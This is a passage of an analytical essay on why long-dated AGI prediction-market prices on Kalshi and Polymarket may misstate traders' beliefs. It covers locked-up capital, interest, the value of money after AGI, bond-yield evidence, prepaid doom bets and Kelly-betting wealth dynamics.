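Early payouts also raise the price a trader will pay for Yes. Suppose an AGI contract pays Yes holders early, as Kalshi's markets on model releases do, and AGI, if it comes within the ten years, is equally likely to come at any point in them. A dollar from a winning Yes is then worth about 79 cents today instead of 61, so the trader who gives AGI a 40% chance will pay up to 32 cents for Yes instead of 25. The limit for buying No stays at a Yes price of 63 cents.

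### Why the bias runs towards 50 cents

For an event with a 2% chance, the three-year band reaches 13 cents above the trader's belief and less than half a cent below it. At 12 cents, Yes is priced at six times its probability, but a trader who wants 5% a year still won't buy No. No costs 88 cents and pays 98 cents on average, which is a return of less than 4% a year. Enthusiasts can therefore push a long shot's price far above its probability before anyone finds it worthwhile to bet against them, whereas a price only slightly too low attracts buyers.

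Polymarket's market *Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?* shows the effect of locked-up capital when the outcome is hardly in doubt. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that No traded at around 96 cents for months. A $1,000 bet on No would have made about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year, and US government debt paid about as much. Read as a probability, the price of Yes implied a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Some Yes buyers may have been devout or joking. Others may have hoped to resell, since No holders who needed cash for a livelier market later in the year would have to sell, raising the price of Yes.

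The upper limit also falls as the deadline approaches. For the 2% event, it drops from 15.3 cents at three years to 6.7 at one year and 2.4 at one month. If Yes trades at the upper limit throughout, it loses more than four-fifths of its price even though no one has changed their estimate of the event's probability. On an AGI contract, readers would probably take such a fall as evidence that AGI had become less likely.

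The midpoint of the band is 1/2 + *D*(*p* − 1/2), which is always closer to 50% than *p* is. At ten years, it is 20.5 cents for a belief of 2% and 74.6 cents for a belief of 90%. A price can settle anywhere in the band, so the midpoint alone doesn't prove that prices end up nearer 50%. Economists have given two reasons to expect that they do.

Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, pointed to the money that each side has to put at risk. Someone who believes the probability is 20% and finds Yes at 18 cents expects to make 2 cents on a stake of 18, or 11%. If Yes is at 22 cents, the same person would buy No for 78 cents and again expect to make 2 cents, a return of under 3%. Over two years at 5% a year, the money would earn just over 10% elsewhere. The trader therefore buys Yes at 18 cents, which pushes the price up towards 20, but has no reason to buy No when Yes is at 22. Above 50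 cents the asymmetry reverses, because Yes then costs more than No.

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) explains how locked-up capital distorts prices by looking at which traders stay out of the market. Suppose Yes costs 80 cents and traders need a total return of 10% by the deadline. Anyone who puts the chance between 78% and 88% won't trade. That range includes people who think the price is up to eight points too low, but only those who think it is up to two points too high. If traders' beliefs cluster around a central value, the market loses more buyers of Yes than buyers of No, and the price has to fall until the two sides balance. When the price is below 50 cents, it has to rise instead. Page and Clemen simulated markets of 10,000 traders, some risk-neutral and some risk-averse. The distortion appeared in every case and was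 strongest near 0 and 100%.

Neither explanation requires any trader to be wrong about the event, and both imply that the bias disappears at 50%. Lockup should therefore bias the median date for AGI, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, less than it biases the chance of AGI very soon or very late. The band is just as wide at 50%, though, so the price there can still be much too high or much too low.

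### The bias on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested the prediction on Intrade, an online exchange that has since closed. They used 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets, which ran for 205 days on average, and compared each price with how often events at that price happened. Contracts at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents 87.4%. The bias was larger in political markets, with payout rates of 10.9% and 92.8%. When they split the transactions at 100 days before expiry, the earlier prices were more biased.

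It is hard to say how much more biased long-dated prices are. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives Page and Clemen's estimate for horizons beyond 100 days as 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, but that may be a misreading. The 4.7 matches the gap between price and payout rate for 20-cent contracts over all horizons. The 10.9 matches the percentage of 20-cent political contracts that paid out, which is a gap of 9.1 points.

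Lockup is also unlikely to explain the whole bias. Bürgi and colleagues found that long shots were overpriced on Kalshi even in the last ten days before markets closed, when tying up money costs almost nothing. And some bias would remain on Intrade even if traders were perfectly patient. At a price of 80 cents, Yes buyers supply four-fifths of the money. If everyone bets the same amount, four-fifths of traders must believe that the chance is above 80%, so the median belief is higher than the price. Only the extra bias at long horizons can count as evidence of lockup, and Page and Clemen acknowledge that it might instead arise because traders have less information about distant events.

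The bias was large enough to make money from. Page and Clemen calculated that, in the half of the markets that opened after mid-January 2005, buying everything priced above 50 cents and selling everything below it returned 9.55% on average. For someone with a discount rate of 25% a year, the discounted profit would have been zero. That rate is high, though perhaps not for a gambler who wants to bet the same money again next week.

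The long-horizon bias persisted even on Intrade, which paid interest at a bank rate on balances over $20,000. Page and Clemen suggest that skilled traders want much more than a bank rate because they can earn more by trading on the exchange. A trader who makes 2% per bet earns over 10% after five bets, but can't make those bets with money tied up in a one-year contract. If Page and Clemen are right, the traders most likely to correct an AGI contract's price, those who consistently profit on milestone markets, also lose the most by tying up money in that contract.

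Some trades on Intrade took place at prices the theory rules out, and prices very close to 0 or 100% were fairly accurate. If every trader discounts, nobody should pay more than *D* for either side, however certain the outcome. At 5% a year, that means no trades above 95 cents with a year to go. Page and Clemen guess that the people still trading at such prices enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence what others would think. Moving the price for that purpose would take little money in a barely traded AGI contract.

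The Intrade data are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size on AGI contracts. The longest market ran for 649 days, and about two-thirds of the transactions were in sport. When Maresca extended Page and Clemen's fitted curve to two years and to events with a 5% or 95% chance, it implied a bias of more than 30 points, which Maresca considered implausible.

### Measuring the discount on Polymarket

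A price below a dollar can reflect doubt about the outcome or the cost of waiting for the money. Gebele and Matthes separated the two with contracts whose outcome was hardly in doubt. They treat the price as the expected payout times the discount factor,

*P* = E[*X*] × *D*,

where *X* is 1 if the contract pays and 0 if it doesn't. When the payout is almost certain, E[*X*] is close to 1 and the price is close to *D* itself.

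One study looked at all the markets Polymarket listed up to the end of 2025 and selected those in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row and didn't later collapse, such as a market on whether the Earth is flat. For each length of time to settlement, the study took the highest prices, which should reflect the least doubt about the outcome, and converted their shortfall from a dollar into a yearly return. Traders earned an average of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year for waiting, depending on how strictly the study defined "highest". The 5% in the examples above is therefore about right for Polymarket, at least for bets that feel safe.

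They then checked whether this discount explains why long-dated favourites look underpriced. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, the gap between how often the favourite won and its price grew by about 1.7 points for every extra 100 days. Dividing each price by the estimated *D* reduced this growth by 48% with the strictest definition and 88% with the loosest. The reduction was 56–93% when they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to another, so the result doesn't depend on fitting and testing the curve on the same contracts.

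The 48% deserves more weight than the 88%. A looser definition of "highest" lets in prices that reflect some real doubt, and the method then counts that doubt as discount. Gebele and Matthes also dropped markets in which the favourite later collapsed, which removed some favourites that lost. Favourites in longer markets have more time to collapse, so this may have made long-dated favourites look more underpriced than they were.

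Correcting for the discount hardly improved the forecasts overall. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it lowered the Brier score from 0.1070 to 0.1063. Lockup systematically biases prices, but most of the error in these long-dated forecasts came from not knowing what would happen.

The correction is also much harder to apply to an AGI contract. Yes and No can't both sell at a discount, because together they always pay exactly a dollar. If Yes cost *pD* and No cost (1 − *p*)*D*, the pair would cost less than a dollar, and on Polymarket anyone could buy both and immediately exchange them for a dollar. A discount on one side therefore makes the other more expensive. It is obvious which side is the delayed dollar in the flat-Earth market, but not in Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2030, which was at 71 cents in June 2026. Ignoring any interest paid on the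 position, a 5% annual discount rate makes a dollar paid at the deadline, three and a half years away, worth 84.3 cents. The 71-cent price then implies a probability of 0.71/0.843, or 84%, if hesitant Yes buyers set it, but 1 − 0.29/0.843, or 66%, if hesitant No buyers do.

### An experiment with simulated traders

Real events can't be rerun with a different deadline, so Maresca simulated 400 markets to test the effect of the wait alone. Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Half the traders were told to act with a high tolerance for risk and half with a medium one. Each trader started with $10,000 and a private sample of 200 random draws, which gave a good idea of how likely the event was. The true probability was either 5% or 95%. After ten rounds of trading, the traders put their remaining cash into a safe investment, a risky one or a mixture.

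The event resolved after four days in half the markets and after two years in the other half. Outside investments earned almost nothing over four days, but over two years they returned either a safe 8% or an average of 20%. In half the markets of each length, positions also earned interest at the safe rate.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
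| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added only 0.72 points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Maresca's adaptation of Antweiler's model to the experiment had predicted a bias of about six points, with the 5% event trading at 11.5 cents. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated how much lockup distorts prices, and that lockup mainly keeps money out of the market.

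The small bias is consistent with the no-trade band. A trader who puts the probability at 5% and can earn a safe 8% over the two years won't buy No until Yes costs more than 12 cents. The price could have settled anywhere from about 4.6 to 12 cents, but it stayed near the true probability because the traders' estimates, based on 200 draws each, typically missed by only a point or two, and nobody bought Yes for fun or out of conviction. People who bet on AGI have no such sample to draw on and disagree widely. If one of them bids Yes up to 11 cents, the experiment gives no reason to expect the others to bring it back down.

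Maresca suggests that much of the apparent mispricing in real long-dated markets may reflect genuine uncertainty. That would explain poor Brier scores, but not what Page and Clemen found. Uncertain but well-calibrated traders would pay 15 cents, not 20, for contracts that pay out 15% of the time.

Two years is also short for an AGI contract. If a trader could earn a safe 4% a year and gave Yes a 5% chance, they wouldn't bet against a ten-year contract until Yes cost 36 cents. Language models may not trade as people do. Maresca cites research in which markets of language models had smaller bubbles than human markets and kept prices closer to fundamental value. Such markets are therefore suitable for testing whether the cost of tying up money is enough on its own to keep traders away, but less suitable for estimating how far a price strays when the remaining traders are gamblers and enthusiasts.

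The fall in participation is the more useful result for AGI contracts. Rational traders withdrew most of their money when they had to wait two years and brought most of it back when positions earned interest. More money in the market also makes it harder for one person to move the price.

### What the exchanges pay on AGI contracts

AGI contracts on Kalshi earn interest. When Kalshi introduced interest in October 2024, at 4.05%, it promised to pay on positions "in any markets". In December 2026 it paid 3.5% a year to eligible customers in the United States whose average balance, including positions, was at least $250. The rate can change at any time, so someone who buys a 2030 contract can't know how much interest it will earn. Kalshi pays interest on the current value of a position, not on the original stake. In Maresca's example, a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents earns interest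 on $250 if the price falls to 25 cents.

If the price does not change and a trader wants a return of no more than 3.5% a year, interest eliminates the no-trade band, the range of beliefs at which neither side of a contract is worth buying. The table shows the band that remains on each Kalshi contract for a trader who wants 5%, using April and June 2026 prices and December's interest rate.

| AGI contract on Kalshi | Price of Yes | Range without interest | Range with interest |
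|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 44 cents | 33–53% | 41–47% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2029 | 64 cents | 59–72% | 63–67% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2030 | 71 cents | 66–84% | 69–75% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2031 | 73 cents | 66–91% | 71–79% |

Interest shrinks each range to about a third of its width. But a trader who could invest in stocks instead may want 10% a year, and would then stay out of the 71-cent contract if they put the probability anywhere from 63% to 90%, even with interest. Kalshi itself pays some customers a higher rate, 7%, on the funds behind perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date that follow the price of an asset such as bitcoin.

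Taken at face value, the three any-company prices imply that the yearly chance of an announcement falls from 34% to 19% and then 7%. Lockup may also explain a good part of that fall. Suppose instead that Yes buyers who want 5% set all three prices, so that the belief behind each is at the top of its range. With interest, the yearly chances become 35%, 26% and 14%. Without interest, they would be 40%, 43% and 43%, and the decline would disappear. Yes buyers who count on an early payout would discount less than this, so the true effect of lockup is probably smaller.

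Polymarket pays 4% a year, but only on listed events. In March 2026 the list had 13 entries, all political, such as the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. It included no AGI contract. Gebele and Matthes point out that such a list could hurt the markets left off it, because a trader can hold both Yes and No in a listed event, collect the 4% whoever wins, and then demand more than 4% from everything else. They didn't see a clear effect of this kind in the data. For Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027, lockup mattered little by June 2026 because the deadline was close. A price of 12 cents fits beliefs from about 10% to 12%.

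As an alternative to interest, Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest its customers' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that match each trader's appetite for risk. This would also suit people who would otherwise buy shares. Exchanges can instead let traders take money out early. Some Polymarket events have several outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. If the outcomes are A, B and C, a No on A and a No on B together pay one dollar for certain, plus a second dollar if C happens. Polymarket lets a trader swap the pair for a dollar in cash and a Yes on C, so only the uncertain part stays locked up. By Gebele and Matthes's formula, a near-certain No that would sell for 96 cents in an ordinary market should sell for about 99.2 cents in an event with six outcomes. Prices in these linked markets did stay closer to a dollar.

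AGI contracts with separate deadlines can't work this way, because an announcement in 2028 would pay out on all of "before 2029", "before 2030" and "before 2031". An exchange could instead ask which year the first announcement will come in, with "later or never" as the last answer. Traders who thought most of the years unlikely could then recover most of their stake immediately.

Manifold's users can't invest its play money in bonds or shares, but while it is locked up they can't bet it on other questions either. A user who expects to gain 20% a year on short questions values a point in ten years at only 16% of a point today, a steeper discount than any in the examples above. Manifold has experimented with lending users back part of their stakes for this reason. Metaculus takes no stakes, so lockup can't affect its forecasts. If Kalshi and Metaculus ran identically worded AGI questions with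 the same deadline, the gap between their numbers would give some idea of how much lockup distorts Kalshi's price, though part of the gap would come from differences between the two crowds.

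## Does a payout after AGI is built have its usual value?

Locked-up capital distorts a long-dated price even if a dollar will be equally useful to the trader with or without AGI. In a milestone market, it is safe to assume a dollar will be equally useful either way, because the release of another model hardly changes what anyone can do with $100. AGI might change that a great deal. A trader who thinks AGI will make everyone rich would expect to have little use for the winnings from a Yes contract, while one who thinks AGI will take their job would expect to need them badly. After a catastrophe, the trader may be dead or the exchange may no longer pay.

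### From a belief to a price

Let λ be the value of a dollar to a trader in a world with AGI, relative to its value in a world without it. Suppose the trader puts the chance of AGI at *p* and buys Yes for *c*. If AGI arrives, they gain 1 − *c* dollars, each worth λ. If it doesn't, they lose *c* dollars of ordinary value. The bet breaks even when λ*p*(1 − *c*) = (1 − *p*)*c*, so the highest price worth paying is

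*c* = λ*p* / (λ*p* + 1 − *p*).

For someone who thinks AGI is 40% likely, Yes is worth 25 cents (0.2/0.8) if money is worth half as much after AGI (λ = 0.5), and 57 cents (0.8/1.4) if money is worth twice as much (λ = 2). If money will be worthless after AGI, Yes is worth nothing however likely AGI is.

λ is an average over very different futures. Suppose a trader thinks that AGI has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that makes money worthless, a 40% chance of a boom that halves the value of a dollar to them, and a 50% chance of costing them their wages and doubling it. Then λ = 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2, and a belief of 40% becomes a price of 44 cents. The large effects mostly cancel out, but they wouldn't for someone with a safer job or a greater fear of catastrophe.

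Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. If a trader consumes *k* times as much in the AGI world, a standard formula gives λ = *k*^(−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. With γ = 1, doubling consumption halves λ. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that loses a quarter of its consumption when AI displaces it, and sets γ at 4. λ is then about 3.2, so a 40% belief gives a price of 68 cents. These inputs are illustrative, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. The paper is about AI stocks, which the household buys as insurance because it can't buy stakes in private AI companies. The possibility of extinction weakens the reason to buy this insurance, since no one would be alive to collect the payout.

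A Yes contract could serve as the same kind of insurance. A programmer with λ = 2 and an AI shareholder with λ = 0.5 might both put the chance of AGI at 40%, yet both would be willing to trade at any price between 25 and 57 cents. They would be trading because one wanted protection more than the other, not because their beliefs differed. Today's contracts are too small for much of this. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement had about $9,000 of liquidity in June 2026, too little to insure one programmer's salary. A bigger market might attract better forecasters, but it would also attract people seeking insurance.

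The risk that AGI stops the exchange from paying lowers the value of Yes but not of No, because No pays out only if AGI hasn't arrived. Suppose money keeps its usual value but there is a 20% chance that AGI would stop the exchange from paying. A trader who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving will pay up to 32 cents for Yes and up to 60 cents for No. This trader has no reason to buy either side while the price of Yes is between 32 and 40 cents.

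### Contracts that pay on an announcement

This matters less for a contract that pays on a company's announcement. When Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" in September 2026, a dollar still bought as much the next day. Suppose four in five announcements of AGI would leave the value of money unchanged, and the fifth would come with a transformation. λ then averages 0.9 if the transformation halves the value of money, and 1.2 if it doubles that value. Someone who believes the contract has a 40% chance of paying would price it between 37.5 and 44 cents, instead of between 25 and 57 cents if every announcement came with a transformation.

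The table applies the formula in reverse to three prices from June and April 2026. The middle two columns use the values of λ from the announcement example, and the outer two are for the case where every announcement comes with a transformation.

| AGI contract | Price of Yes | Belief if λ = 0.5 | Belief if λ = 0.9 | Belief if λ = 1.2 | Belief if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 (Polymarket) | 12 cents | 21% | 13% | 10% | 6% |
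| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 (Kalshi) | 44 cents | 61% | 47% | 40% | 28% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2030 (Kalshi) | 71 cents | 83% | 73% | 67% | 55% |

The outer columns would be more relevant to a contract on explosive economic growth or mass unemployment, where the event itself changes people's finances. We can't use the milestone record to choose between columns, because λ is close to 1 in every market in it.

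### The argument from interest rates

Bond markets offer some evidence on whether AGI would make money more or less valuable. Buying both Yes and No guarantees a dollar, as a safe bond does. That dollar is worth λ*p* + 1 − *p*. With *p* = 40% and λ = 0.5, it is worth 80 cents, so even a perfectly patient saver would want 25% interest over the life of the bond, or 2.3% a year for ten years. With λ = 2, it is worth $1.40, and the saver would accept a loss of 3.3% a year. Interest rates should therefore be higher if investors expect AGI to reduce the value of money.

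Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this is what the prospect of transformative AI should do. They consider two extreme cases, an AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and an AI that causes human extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case lenders would become scarcer and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise. The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule,

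*r* = ρ + γ*g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ measures impatience, including the chance of not being alive to spend the money. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% lifts the real rate from 3% to 31%.

Actual rates were far below that. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that the US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong, in which case investors could make about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. By the end of March 2026 the rate had reached 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought it showed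 that markets weren't confidently forecasting 30% growth any time soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth.

Chow and colleagues used forecasts from 89 countries and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. That evidence covers ordinary changes in growth, and nobody has data on growth of 30%. The predicted effect of AGI depends on who gets the benefits and what they can buy with them.

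Maresca, who ran the experiment with simulated traders, built a model in which AGI lowers interest rates. According to the abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go largely to people who own risky assets. Those who depend on wages may expect to be poorer, so they save more and accept a lower return. Chow and colleagues had thought in their forum post that inequality would only dampen the rise in rates, because the wealthy mostly determine asset prices and those who gained most would still want to save less. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The economist Scott Sumner also finds it implausible that income would be distributed the way models like Maresca's assume.

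New products could also keep money valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker, who points out that televisions became much better as well as cheaper. If AGI leads to goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, people might save more to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, though extinction risk would still raise rates.

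Uncertainty about growth also pushes interest rates down, because people save as a precaution. Wachter and Wachter estimate that investors expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a large risk around it, and find that this combination raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point. Interest rates can therefore rise only modestly even when investors expect AI to increase growth a lot.

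Another objection is that the market may be unable to correct itself. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argues that no investment firm will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%, since the only useful advice would be to spend the money now. A trader can still profit by betting that bond prices will fall, but only if other investors change their minds while there is time to enjoy the profit. The same is true of a Yes buyer who hopes to resell an AGI contract.

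### Interest rates after AI news

AI news has so far lowered interest rates, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases when Metaculus forecasters brought forward their median date for general AI. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

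"Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines estimates of the long-run real rate, which have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the three-day windows around AI news, the paper's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Christensen and Rudebusch drew on Andrews and Farboodi's work to choose the release dates.

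In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth adds up to about 1.5 points, an odd response to faster progress in AI. They therefore also consider models like Maresca's, in which bond buyers lose out, and the possibility that wealthy shareholders save much of their gains. AI growth might also make US government debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default hardly changed around the releases. Only some of these explanations imply that money would become more valuable after AGI.

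*p* and λ also can't be inferred separately from an interest rate. Suppose the prospect of AGI had added one percentage point a year to the ten-year real rate. Under the two-world formula, that increase would fit either a 19% chance of AGI with λ = 0.5 or a 95% chance with λ = 0.9. Low rates are therefore no reason to dismiss Kalshi's 71% for an announcement before 2030, because investors can expect an announcement without expecting much change in their own finances. Low rates are much better evidence against a high price on a contract that pays only if growth reaches 30%.

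### Paying the pessimist first

A bet can avoid the problem if the person who expects disaster gets the money before it happens. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky can spend the $100 while money is still useful, and he has to repay Caplan only if the world has survived and Caplan can still use the money.

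The odds implied by this bet depend heavily on interest rates. If Caplan could earn nothing elsewhere, he would break even at a 50% chance of doom. At a real return of 2% a year, his $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030, so he would break even at 35%. At 5.5% it would double without any bet, which is why Caplan called the deal mainly a bet that real rates would stay below that level. Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, and another reader raised the risk that Yudkowsky wouldn't repay. One also can't infer Yudkowsky's beliefs from the terms, because he wrote that he was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets and that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view.

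In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes a similar deal with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives to 2030. Caplan would double his money in under four years, a return of at least 19% a year, so Colbourn's terms suggest much more worry about AI than Yudkowsky's did. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger prepaid bet with Colbourn, for €10,000, that runs to the end of 2027.

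By contrast, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if AI has transformed the economy by the end of 2044. One way for Karnofsky to win is for world output to quadruple in real terms. If his own consumption quadrupled too, and γ were 1, each dollar of winnings would be worth a quarter as much to him. Believing he had a 40% chance of winning would then justify a price of only 14 cents per dollar of payout.

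An exchange would struggle to copy the prepaid bet because it would have to either trust thousands of strangers to repay it years later or require collateral, which would tie up the money they were supposed to spend. Prepayment also doesn't help the programmer who wants money after AGI arrives, because the cash arrives while the programmer still has a salary.

### Stakes in shares instead of dollars

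An exchange could accept stakes and pay winners in shares of a stock index fund. Traders would keep earning stock-market returns while they waited, and inflation would erode their winnings less. But the shares may also be worth more or less after AGI. If a share is worth *R* times as many dollars if AGI is built as if it isn't, *R*λ replaces λ in the formula. With *R* = 3, a 40% belief gives a price of 50% of a share at λ = 0.5 and 80% at λ = 2. A dollar contract would trade at 25 cents and 57 cents, so using shares brings the price closer to the belief in the first case and moves it further away in the second.

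The bias disappears only if shares gain value in exactly the proportion that money loses it, so that *R* = 1/λ, and there is little reason to expect that. Chow and colleagues argue that even AI that benefits everyone has an unclear effect on share prices, because it raises future profits but may also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting pattern in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, around model releases. Choosing a different asset also doesn't help if the trader has died or the exchange has closed.

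If an exchange ran the same AGI question in both dollars and shares, the two prices would show how traders expect AGI to affect the stock market. Dividing the odds in the share market by the odds in the dollar market gives *R*. But *p* and λ both cancel in that division, so the chance of AGI would remain unknown.

λ also cancels when two contracts pay only in worlds with AGI, provided that money has the same value whichever of them pays. If "OpenAI is first to build AGI" costs 20 cents and "Google is first" costs 10, traders think OpenAI is twice as likely to get there first, whatever they expect money to be worth afterwards. Those prices would be a fairly clean forecast of who builds AGI, but they would not show when.

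## Can traders learn, or be weeded out, when nothing resolves for years?

Even if a dollar were equally useful with or without AGI, the price of an AGI contract would be only as accurate as its traders' beliefs. Milestone markets can improve as they resolve, because traders who were wrong can change their methods, and those who keep being wrong have less money to bet next time. Traders of a contract on AGI before 2035 may have no outcome to learn from until the mid-2030s.

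### Correcting a method

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes how a forecaster learns from quick results. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes forecasts of overly slow progress to two mistakes. The first was often guessing halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The second was not fully appreciating that, at a steady rate of progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd reports having stopped making both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately after that.

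The correction took only months because new benchmark scores kept arriving. Someone who had made the same two mistakes in a forecast of AGI by 2035, and had forecast nothing else, would have had no missed prediction to explain.

Lessons from short-term questions can also be wrong for long-term ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of "things will change more slowly than you think", which is a good rule for the next month but may be a bad one for the next 20 years. Forecasters often can't tell where their intuitions come from, so they may not know which ones to drop when the horizon gets longer. The essay also notes that forecasting is mostly a hobby, which people give up as their careers advance. Many of those who priced AGI contracts in 2026 may therefore have stopped trading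 by the time the contracts resolve.

Regular outcomes don't guarantee that people learn, either. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September. Alexander adds that some experts see no real anomaly here. But *Crowds Believe in You* found a similar failure in markets on whether people would achieve their own goals. Only 39% of such markets priced at 50% a week before closing resolved Yes, compared with 48% of markets on other topics at the same price.

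### How money moves to the better forecaster

A market can improve even if none of its traders learns. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out how this happens when every trader follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for betting the share of one's wealth that maximizes its growth over a long series of bets. When Yes is priced at *c*, a trader who believes its probability is *p* stakes (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of their wealth on Yes if *p* is above *c*, or (*c* − *p*)/*c* on No if *p* is below *c*.

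When everyone bets like this, the price *c* is again an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their total wealth. Once the contract resolves, a trader who believed the probability was *p* has *p*/*c* times as much money as before if the event happened, and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*) times as much if it didn't.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have $500 and bet on a series of similar questions. Ann always says 40% and Ben always says 25%, so the first price is 32.5 cents. Ann stakes $56 on Yes and Ben stakes $115 on No. If the event happens, Ann has $615 and Ben has $385, and the next price is 34.2 cents because Ann's opinion now carries more weight. The table shows what happens if Ann is right and 40% of the events occur.

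| Questions resolved | Ended in Yes | Ann's money | Ben's money | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $500 | $500 | 32.5 cents |
| 10 | 4 | $632 | $368 | 34.5 cents |
| 50 | 20 | $937 | $63 | 39.1 cents |

The price ends up close to the true rate even though neither trader has changed their mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that money moves between traders exactly as Bayes' law, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, would shift someone's confidence in each of them. In one simulation, 100 traders started with equal wealth and random fixed beliefs about the chance of each event. Ten of the first 15 events happened, and at that point the richest traders were those who believed the chance was about two in three.

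Real traders usually bet more cautiously, which slows this down. If Ann and Ben staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, Ann would have only a little over $600 after 50 questions.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any series of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. They score forecasts by log loss, −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The market's total log loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's initial share of the money. If that trader starts with 1% of the money, the limit is 4.6. This is a tight limit over 1,000 questions, at less than 0.005 per question, but it is almost useless for a single question. The best trader might rightly put AGI at 90%, and a price of 0.9 cents would still satisfy the guarantee.

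### What happens without a payout

No money moves from Ben to Ann while a contract is unresolved. If they bet only on whether AGI arrives before 2035, the price could stay at 32.5 cents for years even if Ann's 40% is right. Each trader's weight in the average depends on how much money they brought, which may depend on a salary or a lucky investment in bitcoin.

Traders could still gain or lose money on other questions. If Ann does well on model releases, she can put more into the AGI contract and move its price towards 40 cents. This is the best argument for expecting profits from milestone contracts to make AGI prices more accurate. But it works only if the traders who predict milestones well also predict AGI well. If Ben is better at predicting release dates, his winnings push the AGI price towards 25 cents. The winners also have to be willing to put their money into AGI contracts, and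 a long lockup is most expensive for them.

### How much one outcome can teach

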